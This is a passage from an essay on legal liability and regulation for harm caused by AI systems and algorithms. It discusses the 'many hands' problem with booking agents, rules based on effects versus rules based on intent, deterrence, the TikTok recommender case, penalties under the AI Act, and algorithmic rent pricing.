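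But the clinic still has to show that the companies are liable. It may fail to do so under a negligence rule, because each agent made an ordinary number of requests and no operator knew about the other nine. Krook calls this a problem of "many hands", in which many people contribute to a bad outcome and none is clearly responsible. The new directive offers some help, because courts assessing a product must consider the foreseeable effect of other products likely to be connected with it. If the makers of booking agents know that thousands of these agents will use the same websites, people may be entitled to expect the agents to slow down when a site struggles. The clinic could not use the directive, because it is a business, but a patient could if the crash led to an injury.

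### Should origin matter?

Rules that apply whether or not influence was intended are easier to enforce when outsiders cannot see how a system is configured. Companies hold most of the logs and experiments that can help establish what happened, and a regulator that had to prove purpose might never finish. Under a rule about effects, the regulator can start with what it can measure.

Such rules also give companies a reason to find out what their systems do. In the earlier example, an app has a one-in-five chance of causing £50 million of harm and would cost £5 million to fix. Suppose a £1 million test would show whether there was a problem. The table gives the company's average cost under two rules, assuming that it fixes any problem it finds.

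| Rule | Without the test | With the test |
|---|---|---|
| The company pays only for harm it knew about | £0 | £2 million |
| The company pays for any harm it causes | £10 million | £2 million |

Under the first rule, the company does best by staying ignorant. A negligence rule lies between the two, because a court may decide that a careful company would have run the test, but the injured person has to convince the court of this. The EU's duty to assess risks goes further than either, since a platform breaks the law by failing to assess them, even if no harm has occurred yet.

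The first reason to consider origin is fairness. A company that plans to make lonely people anxious deserves a harsher response than one that did everything a careful company would do and was unlucky. Most people would accept that the unlucky company should pay for the damage, but far fewer would want to send its managers to prison.

Deterrence is another reason, although it also supports some penalties for unintended harm. A fine cannot make a company prevent harm that nobody could have foreseen, but it can make the company release fewer products. That is useful if the products are dangerous, but it also deprives people of harmless ones. Deliberate harm calls for larger penalties because the company is likely to hide it. If a company gains £10 million from a secret scheme and regulators catch one such scheme in four, the fine has to exceed £40 million to make the scheme unprofitable on average.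 A company that causes harm unintentionally has less to gain from hiding it, at least until it learns what its product has done.

Even when a rule concerns effects, a regulator also needs to know how a product causes harm to choose a remedy, though it may not need to know why the company built it. The Commission did not have to prove what TikTok wanted, but it did have to establish that the algorithm gave more weight to viewing time than to the "not interested" button. Without that finding, it could have told TikTok to do better but not what to change.

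Legislators can disregard intent when defining an illegal practice and still make it a factor in the penalty. Under the AI Act, an unintended effect can be enough to make a practice illegal, but the criteria for setting the fine include whether the company acted intentionally or negligently. A regulator can therefore stop the harm before determining whether the company intended it.

This arrangement works if there is somebody to fine. TikTok controls its whole recommender, so the Commission can order it to change the feed. No landlord controls the rents that separate programs have learned to keep high, so an order against any one landlord would achieve little. Ordering all of them to charge less would amount to setting rents, which a legislature could do openly by capping increases. It could also forbid pricing programs to use competitors' advertised rents, extending the approach in the RealPage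 settlement to public data. Hiding rivals' prices helped make language models compete harder in experiments by Bichler and colleagues. But landlords have long checked what nearby buildings charge, and a program without that information could not respond to a cheaper flat next door by undercutting it.
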